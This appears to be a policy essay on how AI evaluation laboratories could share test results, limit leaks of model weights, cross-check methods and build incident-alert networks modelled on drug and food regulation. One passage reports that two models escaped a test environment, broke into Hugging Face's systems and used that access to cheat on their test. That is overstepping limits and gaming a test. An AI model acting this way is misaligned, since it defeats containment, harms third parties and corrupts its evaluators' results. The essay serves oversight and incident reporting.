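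Medicines laboratories use a restricted database to share information while keeping it secret from outsiders. That database mostly protects commercial information, and a leak would embarrass a company, whereas a leaked record of a successful AI attack could show criminals how to repeat it. AI testing laboratories could share the score, the conditions and the number of attempts with all members, and give only a few of them the full record.

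The most capable models also come almost entirely from the United States and China. European countries make medicines and buy them from one another, so each has a reason to treat its neighbours' laboratories well. Most members of the AI network have no leading developer of their own and can offer less in return for access. In 2026 the White House temporarily asked developers not to give AISI early access, which showed how quickly even a close ally can lose access. The European Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who gets the most advanced models, and is preparing a plan for what to do if a company or foreign government withdraws access.

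China is not a member of the network, but many of its best models are open-weight, so members could most easily start by sharing results on those. The American centre has already published assessments of several Chinese models, which other members could check. If the results agreed, members would have evidence that they could trust one another's work before they had to rely on it for a private model.

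### Leaks

Developers worry about how many outsiders can access their models. If ten laboratories each held a copy of a model's weights, and each had an independent 2% chance a year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be about 18%. The real probability is unknown, but it grows with each extra copy.

One argument for mutual recognition is that fewer laboratories would need a model's weights. If ten countries accept one laboratory's result, the developer has to arrange access once instead of ten times. Drug companies also prefer a single test, although mainly to save time and samples.

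### The danger of using one method

Common methods make results comparable, but a flaw in a method affects every laboratory that uses it. The contaminated heparin would have passed in any laboratory that used the standard potency test.

Suppose a method fails to detect a dangerous ability 30% of the time because it gives the model the wrong tools. If ten laboratories use it, they will all miss the ability in the same cases, so the chance of missing it stays at 30%. If two laboratories use unrelated methods that each miss it 30% of the time, the chance that both miss it is 9%. Real teams read the same papers and share some assumptions, so the true figure would be between 9% and 30%.

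A network could use one common method for comparing models and ask a second laboratory to use its own method whenever a wrong result would have serious consequences. The second laboratory should not see the first one's result until it has finished, or it may stop looking for errors once the figures agree. These second tests would take up some of the staff freed by sharing work, but far fewer than would be needed if every country tested everything.

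### Alerts

Laboratories can warn one another of danger before they agree to recognise one another's results. Under Article 50 of the EU's general food law, a member state that restricts or withdraws a food because it threatens health must immediately notify the European Commission, which passes the notice to the other members. For the most urgent cases, the detailed rules give the country at most 48 hours to send the notice and the Commission 24 hours to pass it on. The notice identifies the product and the danger, and where possible the batch and the countries that received it. Businesses must also tell their own authority when they think food they have sold may be harmful.

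AI alerts are much less organised. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, using a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Stan describes this as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's working systems.

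Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives its signatories, which include OpenAI, two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI broke these rules. The intrusion may not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident, or OpenAI may have filed a confidential report that Benifei didn't know about. Until 2 August, the Commission had no power to fine a developer for failing to report.

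Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU had been affected. A food authority would expect to learn which countries were affected from the first notice or soon afterwards. AI companies may not know, since an agent that reaches the internet leaves no delivery records, but they can usually search their own logs.

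Even a prompt report to the AI Office might not reach the people who need it. The food system depends on a contact point in every country to pass warnings on. The AI Act also requires single contact points, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about theirs, although the deadline was August 2025. The Act does not oblige the AI Office to warn AISI or any other evaluator outside the EU. In the United States, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Neither law requires the state to alert other countries.

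The Commission has opened other reporting channels so that it does not depend entirely on developers for information. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach of the rules it enforces, businesses that build on a model can report the model's developer, and people who work with developers can report problems confidentially. Food authorities similarly learn about some dangers from customers and employees.

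An AI alert network would have to be more careful than the food system about what it published. If a laboratory finds a phrase that defeats many models' safeguards, a public warning would give criminals the phrase. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a repair. Laboratories could similarly send an immediate confidential notice to other laboratories and affected developers, then issue a public notice once the danger has passed. The notice should give the model's version, what it did, the tools it had and any known victims, so that other laboratories can check whether similar models do the same thing.

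Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it and the EU supports it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The call sets no deadlines, so a company could warn governments weeks after an intrusion and still claim to have kept its promise.
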